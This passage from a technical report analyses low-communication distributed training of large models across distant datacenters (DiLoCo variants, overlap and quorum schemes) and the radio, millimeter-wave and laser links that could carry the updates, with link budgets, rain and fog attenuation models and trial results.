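The product in the last column is almost constant, as it would be if the limit on unacknowledged data, rather than the line's capacity, held the rate down. At 293 Mbit/s, the 0.5 TB of the reference case would take nearly four hours to send instead of 1,000 seconds. If the same limit applied to a geostationary link, one connection would carry only about 25 to 50 Mbit/s, depending on whether the measured latencies are round-trip or one-way.

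Opening several connections at once solves most of the problem, because each connection has its own limit. Palak and colleagues used parallel connections and got about 5 Gbit/s between two virtual machines at every distance they tried, from nearby American datacenters to Asia. Adding more connections did not raise the total. They attribute this to the cloud provider's cap on each machine, so a site could presumably go faster by using more machines.

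They also trained models on six GPUs in three datacenters, with an exchange at every step. At 40 ms of latency, each step took more than 15 times as long as in a single datacenter. Nearly all of the added time came from the connection's low bandwidth rather than directly from the latency. The smaller of their two test models has 412 million parameters per layer. At 293 Mbit/s, exchanging the gradients of one such layer among six machines takes about 37 seconds, while ten consecutive delays of 40 ms add up to 0.4 seconds.

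Their links were also very steady. Over 24 hours, the data rate between the eastern United States and Southeast Asia varied by 0.8% (standard deviation divided by the mean). They measured this on Microsoft's own network, which loses few packets. Ordinary TCP treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down, so on a radio link with frequent errors, a long delay could reduce the data rate more than these measurements suggest. Engineers can correct errors before they reach TCP, or use a different protocol.

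### Training while the update is in transit

Sites can avoid waiting by continuing to train for τ more steps while an exchange is under way. The chips then never stop, provided that

transfer time + delay ≤ τ × t

In the reference case at 4 Gbit/s, sending the whole model at once requires a τ of about 100, a full synchronization interval. If the model is split into 25 fragments, the sites exchange one every four steps, and each takes 40 seconds to send. τ can then be 5, which means each fragment is five steps old when it arrives. Five steps take 50 seconds, which leaves 10 seconds for propagation and other delays.

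In *Streaming DiLoCo*, the average for a fragment arrives τ steps after the site sent its own outer gradient, and the site applies it to the last shared version of the fragment. It then has two versions: the new shared one, and its own, which includes the τ steps taken in the meantime. The site mixes them:

new fragment = α × own version + (1 − α) × shared version

With α = 0, the site discards its own recent steps on that fragment, and with α = 0.5, it averages its own version of the fragment with the incoming one.

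Douillard and colleagues varied the delay τ from 1 to 20 steps on a model with 500 million parameters. Up to τ = 10, the loss rose by less than 0.2%. They recommend a τ of 5 or less, because a longer overlap hardly improved utilization in their simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model. The two sites can also use different values of τ. When one site received its updates after one step and the other after up to five, the loss rose only slightly, so a link that is slower in one direction does not have to delay both sites.

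*Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) went further and let each exchange take an entire round. In the simple version, the sites finish a round, send their outer gradients, and apply the average only at the end of the following round. By then the average is a full round out of date, and the model learns noticeably worse.

Their improved version uses the fact that a site already has its own outer gradient and only has to wait for the others. At the end of each round, it combines its own new outer gradient with the ones the other sites sent a round earlier. For M sites, the update at site m is

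update = (1/M) × (own outer gradient from this round + sum of the others' outer gradients from the last round)

They compared the methods on a 500-million-parameter model with two sites, H = 30 and steps of 0.08 seconds:

| Method | Time allowed for the exchange | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sites wait | 0 s | 2.67 |
| Overlap of one step | 0.08 s | 2.67 |
| Overlap of one round, simple version | 2.4 s | 3.01 |
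| The same with a lower outer learning rate | 2.4 s | 2.73 |
| Overlap of one round, eager version | 2.4 s | 2.69 |
| Overlap of two rounds, eager version | 4.8 s | 2.73 |

Eager updates therefore raise the loss by about 0.7% with an overlap of one round and 2.2% with two. This increase may shrink in longer training runs. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the gap in loss between eager updates and a one-step overlap fell from 0.03 to 0.01 as Kale and colleagues increased the training data from 25 to 250 billion tokens. On a simulated 1 Gbit/s link, the 250-billion-token run would take 6.75 hours with eager updates, 8.75 hours with the one-step overlap and 1,097 hours with ordinary training.

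Two details make the method look better than it might be in practice. With two sites, half of each update is a round old, but with eight sites, seven eighths would be. The simulated data rates are also too low. For a 1-billion-parameter model with 4-bit numbers, 0.1-second steps and H = 100, the simulation gives 0.2 Gbit/s, although the sites have to send 0.4 Gbit/s on average. The simulated rates for *Decoupled DiLoCo* have the same discrepancy. Eager updates let a link run at the required average rate, but they cannot reduce that rate.

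On this evidence, small fragments with a τ of about 5 seem the better choice for a slow link. Eager updates are more useful where deliveries are irregular and a site may wait most of a round for one.

### When a link drops out

Radio, laser and satellite links fail more often than fiber, so an update sent over them is more likely not to arrive. When that happens in ordinary training, or in earlier versions of DiLoCo, all the other sites have to wait.

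In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, the central synchronizer waits only for a quorum, a minimum number of sites that have reported, and gives any missing site a weight of zero. Most of the experiments used a quorum of one. On its own, such a low quorum works badly, because the synchronizer often continues as soon as the fastest site reports and leaves out the rest. The system therefore adds a grace window, a short extra wait for slower sites. To avoid delaying anyone, the window has to fit into the time left before the update is due:

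slack = τ × t − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

The experiments used τ = 2. Steps in the reference case take 10 seconds, so the quorum, the grace window and the transfer would together have to fit into 20 seconds.

One experiment tested these rules on a 2-billion-parameter model with eight sites that used two kinds of chips. The slowest site was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers varied the speeds by a further 10%.

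| Quorum | Grace window | Share of time spent on useful steps | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | no | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 of 8 | no | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 of 8 | yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With the grace window, the sites never stopped and the model was about as good as when they all waited for each other.

The system also tolerated site failures well. The researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and simulated failures at the rate they assumed for 1.2 million chips, more than one a minute. Eight decoupled sites spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that continues on the remaining chips after each failure. Text scores were nearly identical, at 69.8 for the decoupled sites and 69.7 for ordinary training, and vision scores were 58.6 and 59.4.

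These experiments simulated failing chips. When a link fails instead, the disconnected site's chips still work, so it keeps training alone and its weights drift away from the others. In effect, its synchronization interval gets longer. When the link returns, the site does not have to send the exchanges it missed, because its current weights already include all the changes since the last completed exchange. A slow link can therefore skip an exchange without creating a backlog.

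The synchronizer also weights each site's contribution by the number of tokens processed since its last update, multiplied by the number of tokens per step. Under this rule, a site that trained alone for three intervals would return with three times its normal weight. It is hard to tell whether that helps or harms the model after a long outage, because in the experiments the site itself had stopped.

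A site that has lost its weights, or has been out of action for too long, needs a full copy, which a 4 Gbit/s link is too slow to provide in the reference case. The site supplying the copy keeps training, and the recovering site stores any fragments that arrive during the copying and applies them at the end. The copying must finish within one cycle so that the new copy is never more out of date than the others can be. But a site that has lost only its link still has its weights and optimizer state, and after a short outage the normal cycle replaces every fragment within H steps.

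Short outages should therefore do little harm to low-communication training. A link with 99% availability is down for an average of 864 seconds a day. Even a single outage of that length would be shorter than one synchronization interval in the reference case. The quorum helps two sites less than it helps eight, because when the only link between two sites fails, neither has another site to average with. Long outages are a greater concern in both cases, and their effect depends on how long sites can train without synchronizing.

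### How far apart the exchanges can be

In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues tested intervals of 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps on a model with 150 million parameters. Each site trained on a different kind of text, which should make the copies harder to reconcile. Quality declined as the interval grew, but only mildly up to 1,000 steps, where perplexity was 2.9% higher than at 50 steps and loss was about 1% higher.

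In the same study, adding sites improved the model. Perplexity fell from 16.23 with one site to 15.02 with eight and 14.96 with 64. But each site brought its own chips and data, so 64 sites used 64 times as much computation as one. The result shows that many copies can be averaged without ruining the model, but it is weak evidence of how efficient this is.

Charles and colleagues made the fairer comparison by keeping the total amount of training data the same however many sites took part. They used H = 30 and compared the final loss with that of ordinary training:

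| Model size | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

More sites made the model worse at every size, but the penalty was much smaller for larger models, and training across two sites ended up slightly better than ordinary training. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo keeps improving relative to ordinary training as models grow. This holds up to 2.4 billion parameters, but from there to 10 billion the penalty for four sites stayed at about 0.3%. They predicted the settings for the two largest models from smaller ones instead of tuning them separately, which may have hidden a further improvement.

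Charles and colleagues also varied H, the number of steps between exchanges, from 1 to 300. Exchanging at every step gave the worst results, probably because the outer optimizer is not suited to such small updates. Above H = 1, the loss rose with H, but less for larger models. This contradicts Koneputugodage and colleagues, who found that larger models tolerated long intervals less well. The outer learning rate, which controls how far each outer update moves the weights, may explain the difference. Charles and colleagues tuned it for each interval and found that longer intervals need a higher value, so a study that kept it fixed could make long intervals look worse than they are.

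Long intervals are also harder to combine with late updates. Kale and colleagues raised H to 500, which also increased the time each exchange could take. With eager updates, the loss was 2% higher than at H = 30; with the simple version, it was 6% higher than at H = 5.

The longest interval in any of these experiments is 2,000 steps. With 10-second steps, that is about five and a half hours, and the reference case would then need only 0.2 Gbit/s. But the model in that test was more than 6,000 times smaller than the one in the reference case. Some shipments of storage drives would require exchanges a day apart, or every 8,640 steps, which is more than four times the longest interval tested.

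## Microwave and millimeter-wave radio links

Low-communication training between two sites needs an average of roughly 4 to 17 Gbit/s, and short outages do it little harm. Commercial radio equipment can reach those rates, but only over short distances. Connecting two distant datacenters would therefore require a chain of relay stations, each with a dish pointed at the next station and a clear view of it. The path between two neighboring stations is called a hop. Phone companies have built such chains for decades, and they still use radio hops to connect mobile masts to their networks. Ericsson, which makes this equipment, puts the number of transceivers in use at about 10.5 million in its yearly *Microwave Outlook* (2025).

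### What determines the data rate

The data rate of a radio link is the product of four numbers:

data rate = channel width × bits per hertz × polarizations × spatial streams

Channel width is the range of frequencies, measured in hertz, that a link may use. The transmitter sends data by changing the strength and phase of a radio wave. Each change is called a symbol, and the transmitter can send roughly one symbol per second for each hertz of channel width. With QPSK modulation, the transmitter chooses each symbol from four combinations of strength and phase, so a symbol carries 2 bits. With 128-QAM, it chooses from 128 combinations, so a symbol carries 7 bits, but error correction and the gaps between channels reduce the useful rate to about 5 bits per second per hertz.

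A receiver can tell 128 combinations apart only if the signal is much stronger than the noise. Claude Shannon's formula gives the upper limit:

bits per hertz ≤ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

Because of the logarithm, doubling the signal power adds at most one bit per hertz, whereas doubling the channel width nearly doubles the data rate, as long as the signal stays well above the noise. Engineers who want more capacity therefore move to higher frequencies, where wider channels are available.

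A link can also send two signals on the same frequencies, one with horizontal and one with vertical polarization, and the receiver separates them. Polarization is the direction in which the electric field oscillates. According to Ericsson, a 1,000 MHz channel with 128-QAM and both polarizations carries 10 Gbit/s, which is 5 bits per second per hertz on each polarization.

Spatial streams require two or more antennas at each end. If the antennas are far enough apart, the paths between them differ enough in length for the receiver to separate the signals, and two antennas at each end double the rate. The best separation is about √(λd/2), where λ is the wavelength and d is the length of the hop. That is 3 meters for 5 km at 80 GHz, but 26 meters for 50 km at 11 GHz, which requires a very tall tower. Ericsson simulated 1,619 links in three European cities and found that 13% were too long for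 this method with antennas at most 2 meters apart.

### The frequency bands

Regulators set maximum channel widths, which differ between countries. Most of the channel widths and equipment rates below come from Ericsson, which sells radios for these bands.

Long-distance links mainly use the lower part of the 6–42 GHz range. In a submission to Ofcom, the British regulator, Ericsson gives 112 and 224 MHz as the wide channels in these traditional bands. These channels would carry about 1.8 and 3.6 Gbit/s at 8 bits per hertz on each of two polarizations, which is realistic in good conditions. A single hop can span tens of kilometers. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, based one of its outage formulas on measurements of hops between 33 and 64 km at 4 and 6 GHz.

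The E-band covers 71–76 and 81–86 GHz, so a link can use up to 5 GHz in each direction. It is the highest band in wide commercial use and accounts for about 8% of installed transceivers. With both polarizations, current equipment carries 10 Gbit/s in a 1,000 MHz channel and 20 Gbit/s in a 2,000 MHz channel. Ericsson said in 2026 that links of up to a few kilometers can carry 10 Gbit/s.

*Design and Implementation of ARA Wireless Living Lab for Rural Broadband* (2024) reports results from a research network in Iowa that runs microwave and millimeter-wave links over the same 10.15 km path. The 11 GHz microwave link reached 892 Mbit/s, 97% of its theoretical limit. The 80 GHz millimeter-wave link reached at most 6.36 Gbit/s, against a limit of 10 Gbit/s, and was more sensitive to weather.

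The W-band (92–114 GHz) has almost twice as much spectrum as the E-band, but its radios are still in trials. ABI Research's *Microwave Backhaul Ascending Toward the W-Band* describes a trial by Ericsson, Deutsche Telekom and the Greek operator Cosmote that reached 5.7 Gbit/s over 1.5 km and more than 10 Gbit/s over 1 km. Ericsson expects the D-band (130–174.5 GHz) to need many more years of research before commercial deployment, mainly because transmitters are still too weak for hops of a kilometer or more.

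Experiments have reached very high data rates in the D-band. *Hybrid Free-space-optics and Millimetre-wave D-band Transmitter enabled by Optically Harmonically Locked Lasers* (2026) reports 102 Gbit/s per channel. *Dual band wireless transmission over 75-150GHz millimeter wave carriers* (2023) reports 173.5 Gbit/s across the W and D bands combined, using 75 GHz of bandwidth. Both are proofs of concept and provide little evidence of how a tower-mounted radio would perform over several kilometers.

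| Band | Wide channels | Current equipment, each direction | Hop length | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–42 GHz | 112–224 MHz | about 2–4 Gbit/s per channel | tens of km at the lower frequencies | 0.9 Gbit/s over 10 km |
| E-band | up to 2,000 MHz | 10–20 Gbit/s | a few km | 6.4 Gbit/s over 10 km; 102 Gbit/s over 20 km with a military prototype |
| W-band | 2,000 MHz in Ericsson's calculations | trials only | 90% of E-band | over 10 Gbit/s at 1 km |
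| D-band | 2,000 MHz in Ericsson's calculations | none on sale | 60% of E-band | 102 Gbit/s per channel in an experiment |

### A link budget for 5 km at 80 GHz

A link budget adds up every gain and loss between the transmitter and the receiver. Gains and losses are in decibels (dB), where each 10 dB is a factor of ten, and power is in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt.

The largest item is free-space loss. A radio wave spreads out as it travels, so the receiving antenna catches only a tiny part of it. With the frequency f in gigahertz and the distance d in kilometers,

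free-space loss = 92.45 + 20 log₁₀ f + 20 log₁₀ d

At 80 GHz over 5 km, the free-space path loss is 92.45 + 38.06 + 13.98, or about 144.5 dB. The gain of the dishes at both ends offsets most of this loss. A dish half a meter wide concentrates an 80 GHz signal into a beam about half a degree across, which gives a gain of 50 dB.

Suppose the transmitter sends 20 milliwatts on each polarization and the link uses a 2,000 MHz channel. An ordinary receiver adds its own noise, here 8 dB more than the unavoidable thermal noise.

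| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Transmitter power | 13 dBm |
| Gain of the two antennas | +100 dB |
| Free-space loss | −144.5 dB |
| Absorption by dry and humid air | about −2 dB |
| Received power | −33.5 dBm |
| Noise in the receiver | −73 dBm |
| Signal above noise, without rain | 39.5 dB |

By Shannon's formula, 5 bits per hertz requires a signal 15 dB above the noise. Real equipment needs more, and an extra 8 dB is a reasonable allowance. The link can then carry 20 Gbit/s with 16.5 dB to spare, which is its fade margin. At 1 bit per hertz, the link would carry only 4 Gbit/s but would have a margin of 31.5 dB.

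Rain uses up the margin. Raindrops are about as large as the wavelength at 80 GHz (3.7 mm), and they absorb and scatter the signal strongly. ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005) calculates the loss per kilometer as

loss per km = k × R^α

where R is the rain rate in millimeters per hour, and k and α depend on frequency and polarization. At 80 GHz with horizontal polarization, k is 1.1704 and α is 0.7115. For much of Europe, Ericsson assumes a rain rate of 32 mm/h, which rain exceeds for 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. The loss is then 13.8 dB per kilometer. Designers can look up the rate for a particular place in ITU's *Characteristics of precipitation for propagation modelling* (2025).

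Very heavy rain usually falls in small areas, so it rarely covers the whole hop at full strength. The ITU therefore multiplies the length of the hop by a distance factor:

r = 1 / [0.477 × d^0.633 × R^(0.073α) × f^0.123 − 10.579 × (1 − e^(−0.024d))]

For this hop, r is 0.66 and the loss is 13.8 × 5 × 0.66, or about 45.5 dB. Even the 4 Gbit/s setting cannot absorb that much, so the link fails during the worst 0.01% of the time.

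Lighter rain is much more common. For other percentages of time p, the ITU's power law at 80 GHz comes to

loss = 0.096 × 45.5 × p^−(0.672 + 0.082 log₁₀ p)

The loss on the 5 km hop thus exceeds 4.4 dB for 1% of the year, 17 dB for 0.1% and 24 dB for 0.05%. These equations are from the ITU's Recommendation P.530-18, and the ITU considers them valid up to at least 100 GHz and 60 km. The ITU has since replaced that edition with *Recommendation P.530-19* (2025), so a designer should check the result against the newer text.

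Rain has far less effect at lower frequencies. At 32 mm/h, it causes a loss of 1.2 dB per kilometer at 11 GHz. The model gives a total loss of 20 dB over a 50 km hop at that frequency, less than half the loss over 5 km at 80 GHz. Above the E-band, rain loss rises only slightly, to 14.5 dB per kilometer at 100 GHz and 15 dB at 150 GHz. The shorter reach of D-band radios must therefore come mostly from their weak transmitters and higher free-space loss.

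### Range, rate and availability

Modern radios use adaptive modulation to switch between 20 and 4 Gbit/s as conditions change. The receiver measures the signal continuously, and when rain weakens it, the transmitter sends fewer bits per symbol, which slows the link until the rain passes. The link fails only when the signal is too weak for the simplest modulation.

The link margins and the rain model together determine how often each data rate is available. A 10 km hop has 6 dB more free-space loss and 2 dB more absorption than a 5 km hop, and its signal passes through more rain.

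| Data rate | Bits per hertz | Available on a 5 km hop | Available on a 10 km hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Gbit/s | 5 | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 12 Gbit/s | 3 | 99.95% | 99.7% |
| 4 Gbit/s | 1 | 99.97% | 99.87% |

Doubling the length of the hop makes outages at 4 Gbit/s about five times as common. An operator has to trade off hop length, data rate and reliability. A larger dish or a stronger transmitter adds a few decibels, but in heavy rain that extends the hop by only a few hundred meters.

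Phone companies usually can't accept many outages. Ericsson gives 99.995% availability as the typical requirement for a link with no backup in a lower band, which allows 26 minutes of outage a year. This is one reason equipment makers quote such short hop lengths for the E-band. Low-communication training could tolerate 99% availability on each route, so it could use longer hops with the same radios.

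Outages also have to be short compared with the synchronization interval. The ITU estimates the number of rain fades of 10 seconds or more per year as 1 + 1,313 × p^0.945, based on measurements of 27 links between 12 and 83 GHz. On the 5 km hop, rain would interrupt the 4 Gbit/s service about 43 times a year, for just over three minutes on average. The reference case exchanges updates every 1,000 seconds, so an average outage would delay part of one exchange. Some outages would last much longer, because the distribution of fade lengths is skewed.

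Climate changes these figures a good deal. With a rain rate of 62 mm/h, which Ericsson uses for India, the 5 km hop would carry 20 Gbit/s about 99.8% of the time and 4 Gbit/s about 99.93% of the time. Wet snow and ice on the antenna can also cause large losses, which the rain formula does not include.

When the sun heats one side of a tower, the tower bends slightly, which can turn a beam as narrow as half a degree away from the next dish. Ericsson's *Microwave Outlook 2026 report* (2026) calls this the sunflower effect and finds that mounting the antenna halfway down the tower reduces the tilt by about half. The report also describes a method for combining E-band radios with radios in lower bands, which used more than 99% of their combined capacity in tests. Such a pair would still provide a slower connection in rain that stops the E-band.

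### A 100 km chain for the reference case

For sites 100 km apart, the reference case requires 4 Gbit/s with 4-bit updates, or 16 Gbit/s with 16-bit updates. One E-band radio at each end of every hop could supply either rate by using both polarizations of a 2,000 MHz channel in each direction.

To estimate the availability of the whole chain, one can add up the outages of all the hops:

| Chain | Stations | At least 4 Gbit/s | Full 20 Gbit/s |
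|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hops of 5 km | 21 | 99.5% | 97.9% |
| 10 hops of 10 km | 11 | 98.7% | about 93% |

This sum somewhat overstates the outage, because a storm over two hops causes one outage rather than two. The ITU cites a study of routes parallel to the direction storms move. The actual outage was about 65% of the sum for ten 10 km hops and about 40% for ten 5 km hops. The study assumed that each hop was out 0.03% of the time, close to the 0.026% for the 5 km hops at 4 Gbit/s. If its outage were also 40% of the sum, the longer chain of 5 km hops would carry at least 4 Gbit/s for 99.8% of the time.

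On these figures, either chain is good enough for 4 Gbit/s. The 16 Gbit/s case is less certain. A chain of 10 km hops that ran at 20 Gbit/s for 93% of the time would average at least 18.6 Gbit/s, which is enough in theory. But the 80 GHz link in Iowa, which is almost exactly 10 km long, reached only 64% of its theoretical limit. If every hop did the same, the chain would carry about 13 Gbit/s, and the operator would need the 5 km hops or a second channel. Using the whole E-band would allow about 50 Gbit/s, which would also cover the 28 Gbit/s that each of eight sites needs for 16-bit updates every 100 steps.

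Links at lower frequencies need far fewer towers. At 11 GHz, two 50 km hops would connect the sites, with one station halfway between them. At 1.8 Gbit/s per 112 MHz channel, 4 Gbit/s takes three channels, or 336 MHz in each direction. That is a large request for one user, but the 11 GHz band has about 500 MHz in each direction, so it would fit if few other users were nearby. A 16 Gbit/s link would take nine channels, or about 1,000 MHz in each direction. That exceeds the whole band, so the operator would have to combine several bands.

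The towers would also have to be taller. Over 50 km, the Earth's curvature raises the ground at the middle of the path by about 37 meters, even after allowing for the slight downward bending of radio waves in air. The center of the beam must clear the ground and any trees by another 11 meters. On flat ground this means towers of perhaps 60 to 70 meters. Over 5 km the curvature is only about 40 centimeters, and a dish that clears the nearby trees and roofs is usually high enough.

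An operator with access to high ground and licenses in the lower bands could therefore build the 4 Gbit/s route with very little hardware. An operator without them could use the E-band, but would need about ten to twenty sites with electricity and a clear view of each other. Both plans can use existing technology.

### Chains built for financial trading

Trading firms have already paid for much longer radio routes because a chain of radio towers carries price data slightly faster than fiber does. Prices on the futures market in Chicago influence share prices on exchanges in New Jersey, so a firm that learns of a change first can profit from it.

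*Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013), by Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, used license records and industry sources to trace the microwave networks between the two areas. About 20 organizations were building or already operating links. The authors reconstructed 15 fully licensed paths, which accounted for about one twentieth of all the microwave miles licensed in the United States over the previous two years. They estimated that another $5 million or so could bring the better networks within 0.1 milliseconds of the speed-of-light limit. Media reports put the cost of Spread Networks' fiber line, built for the same purpose, at about $300 million.

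*When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) gives that limit as 3.93 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 1,180 km. It describes the networks as close to the limit but expensive to build and run.

These routes show that private companies can obtain the towers and licenses for a chain about twelve times as long as the one in the reference case, and that several can do so along the same corridor. They are much weaker evidence about capacity. Traders pay for a short delay, and the prices and orders they send are small, so their networks had little need for gigabit speeds. Reliable public figures on their data rates are hard to find. A developer would have to plan for capacity from the start, with wider channels and more radios per tower, and might struggle to get enough spectrum for 16 Gbit/s over 1,000 km.

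### The DARPA link and ordinary training

The fastest long radio hop covered here comes from 100G, a program run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA wanted a radio link that could stand in for fiber where troops had none. Benton Institute's *Deployable Radio Frequency Data Backbone to Match Fiber Optic Capacity* lists the program's goals: 100 Gbit/s over more than 200 km between aircraft, and over more than 100 km between the ground and an aircraft at 60,000 feet. The link also had to work through cloud, fog and rain.

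The contractor Northrop Grumman tested a two-way link between fixed points in Los Angeles in January 2018. The link worked at frequencies up to 86 GHz (UPI, 2018). According to the company's announcement, reposted by Yole Group, it covered 20 km and could change its data rate between 9 and 102 Gbit/s from one frame to the next. It ran without errors for short periods at up to 91 Gbit/s.

Microwave Journal reports that the engineers used both polarizations on each antenna and two antennas at each end, so four signals shared the same frequencies. Northrop Grumman had earlier claimed 100 Gbit/s in 5 GHz of bandwidth. Split across four signals, that is 5 bits per second per hertz each, the same as Ericsson's commercial E-band radios with 128-QAM. The higher data rate came from using far more spectrum and a second spatial stream.

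The test met the goal for data rate but covered only a fifth of the distance planned for the ground-to-air link, and the program planned a flight test next. One successful day in Los Angeles is also weak evidence of availability. Under the ITU's model, with European rain, a 20 km hop at 80 GHz would lose more than 10 dB for 1% of the year and more than 40 dB for 0.1%. Such losses matter less for the slow schedule than for a military user, since even the lowest rate of 9 Gbit/s is more than twice what 4-bit updates require.

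Ordinary training that exchanges 16-bit gradients at every 10-second step needs 1.6 Tbit/s between two sites. A link using the whole E-band with both polarizations would carry 50 Gbit/s, so every hop would need 32 links side by side. With 5 km hops and a separate line of masts for each link, the route would have 672 stations. Two spatial streams per link, as in the DARPA link, would halve that to 336.

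The operator could put several links on one structure, but links that reuse the same frequencies must stay out of each other's beams. A half-degree beam is about 44 meters wide after 5 km, so the dishes would have to stand well over 44 meters apart. Otherwise the receivers would need to separate dozens of overlapping signals, which commercial radios cannot do. Rain would also slow or stop all the links on a hop at the same time, which would slow or stop the training.

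Higher bands would reduce the number of parallel links. The E-, W- and D-bands together span about 74 GHz, or 37 GHz in each direction. If regulators opened all of it to one user and D-band radios became as efficient as E-band ones, a single link could carry about 370 Gbit/s. The route would then need five parallel links, with hops short enough for the D-band. *Hybrid Free-space-optics and Millimetre-wave D-band Transmitter* cites an experiment that sent 1 Tbit/s in the D-band alone, so such rates are physically possible. However, nobody sells the equipment for a 100 km chain.

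## Laser links through the air

The E-band gives a radio link at most 10 GHz of spectrum, so ordinary training over radio would need dozens of parallel links. Infrared light offers far more spectrum. In free-space optics, a fiber transceiver feeds its signal into a telescope instead of a cable, and a second telescope several kilometers away catches the beam and puts the light back into fiber. In trials, single beams have carried several terabits per second over a few kilometers, more than two sites need even if they exchange 16-bit gradients at every step. But dense fog, which can last for days, blocks the beam completely.

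### Fiber equipment without the fiber

Long-distance fiber mostly uses wavelengths around 1,550 nanometers because glass absorbs very little light there. Clear air is also transparent at these wavelengths, so a laser link can use the same lasers, amplifiers and receivers as a cable. *5.7 Tb/s Transmission* (van Vliet, van den Hout and colleagues, 2025) describes rooftop terminals in Eindhoven that have fiber connections at both ends and do not process the signal. An operator could attach ordinary commercial transceivers to them.

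The signal in Eindhoven was 1.1 THz wide, about 110 times as wide as the whole E-band. It carried roughly 5 bits per second for each hertz, counting both polarizations, while a commercial E-band radio carries about 10. The laser's higher data rate therefore comes entirely from its wider spectrum.

A laser beam spreads as it travels, though much less than a radio beam. Its smallest possible angle, in radians, is

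beam angle ≈ 1.27 × wavelength / diameter of the beam at the transmitter

A laser beam that starts 3 cm across spreads at an angle of 66 millionths of a radian, so it is about half a meter wide after 7.4 km. A 9 cm telescope at that distance catches a few percent of the light. An 80 GHz radio beam from a half-meter dish is about 130 times as wide. Because laser beams are so narrow, laser terminals can stand close together on one roof without interfering with each other.

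Narrow beams are hard to aim because a slight twist of the building can move the beam off the receiver, so terminals correct their aim continuously. The terminals in *World's First Successful 2 Tbit/s Free-Space Optical Communication Using Small Optical Terminals* (2025), from Japan's national communications research institute, NICT, use a motorized mount for large movements and a tiny tilting mirror for small ones. They can also widen the beam, which wastes light but makes the receiver easier to hit.

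### Turbulence

Warm and cool pockets of air bend light by slightly different amounts. This makes stars twinkle, and it also makes a laser beam's brightness at the receiver rise and fall many times a second. The effect is worst for receivers that put the light back into fiber, because a distorted beam does not focus well onto a fiber core only about a hundredth of a millimeter wide.

Engineers describe the strength of these fluctuations by the Rytov variance:

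σ² = 1.23 × Cₙ² × k^(7/6) × L^(11/6)

Here L is the length of the path in meters, k is 2π divided by the wavelength, and Cₙ² measures how unevenly the air bends light. A variance up to 1 counts as weak to moderate turbulence, and anything above 1 counts as strong. Near the ground, Cₙ² often lies between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹³. For a 4.6 km path at 1,550 nm, a Cₙ² of 10⁻¹⁵ gives a variance of about 0.3 and 10⁻¹⁴ gives about 3, so the same link can go from weak to strong turbulence as the day warms up. Doubling the path multiplies the variance by about 3.6, which is one reason to keep hops short.

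Turbulence is manageable for training. A typical fade lasts milliseconds, and at 400 Gbit/s a 10-millisecond fade loses half a gigabyte of data, which the sender can retransmit. An amplifier in front of the receiver can even out the signal, as in Eindhoven. The modem NICT built can reduce each of its channels from 400 to 100 Gbit/s when conditions worsen, but none of these measures helps against fog.

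### How much light fog removes

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which a dark object's contrast with the sky falls to 2%. Two percent is a loss of 17 dB, so green light, at 550 nm, loses 17 dB over one visibility distance. To get the loss at another wavelength, engineers scale it:

loss per km = (17 / V) × (λ / 550)^(−q)

V is the visibility in kilometers and λ is the wavelength in nanometers. The exponent q describes how much better long wavelengths get through than short ones. The two most common models, Kruse and Kim, give q different values in poor visibility.

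| Visibility | q in the Kruse model | q in the Kim model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 50 km | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 to 6 km | 0.585 × V^(1/3) | 0.16 × V + 0.34 |
| 0.5 to 1 km | 0.585 × V^(1/3) | V − 0.5 |
| below 0.5 km | 0.585 × V^(1/3) | 0 |

At 1,550 nm, this leads to the following losses:

| Visibility | Kruse model | Kim model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km (slight haze) | 0.44 dB per km | 0.44 dB per km |
| 1 km (the limit at which mist counts as fog) | 9.3 dB per km | 10.1 dB per km |
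| 200 m (dense fog) | 60 dB per km | 85 dB per km |

The Kruse and Kim models agree in haze, differ by about 9% when visibility is 1 km, and disagree widely in dense fog. At 200 m visibility, Kruse's exponent gives infrared light an advantage over visible light, while Kim's gives it none. Kim's model makes more physical sense in dense fog because most fog droplets are several times larger than 1.55 micrometers and scatter all these wavelengths about equally. Haze particles are often smaller than the wavelength, so they scatter longer waves less.

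The difference between the Kim and Kruse models matters only for very short links. A link with a fade margin of 30 dB still works with a thousandth of the light it receives in clear weather. In fog with a visibility of 200 m, such a link could cover 350 m by the Kim model and 500 m by the Kruse model. A 7.4 km hop would lose more than 400 dB by either model. Making the laser ten times as powerful would add only about 120 m of range by the Kim model, so no realistic increase in power would get a signal through several kilometers of dense fog.

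### What the trials achieved

In April 2025 NICT sent 2 Tbit/s over 7.4 km across the Tokyo suburbs, from Chofu to Koganei. Five wavelengths carried 400 Gbit/s each. The transmitting terminal had a 3 cm telescope and weighed about 13 kg, and the receiving one had a 9 cm telescope and weighed about 28 kg. The modem fits on a board 20 cm square because NICT built it around transceivers made for datacenters. A year earlier, the same terminals worked over that distance in daylight and strong turbulence with NICT's 10 Gbit/s modem. In its announcement, NICT calls the 2 Tbit/s link stable but does not say how long it ran. It also describes one terminal as the transmitter and the other as the receiver, so the full rate probably went in only one direction, while two training sites would need it in both.

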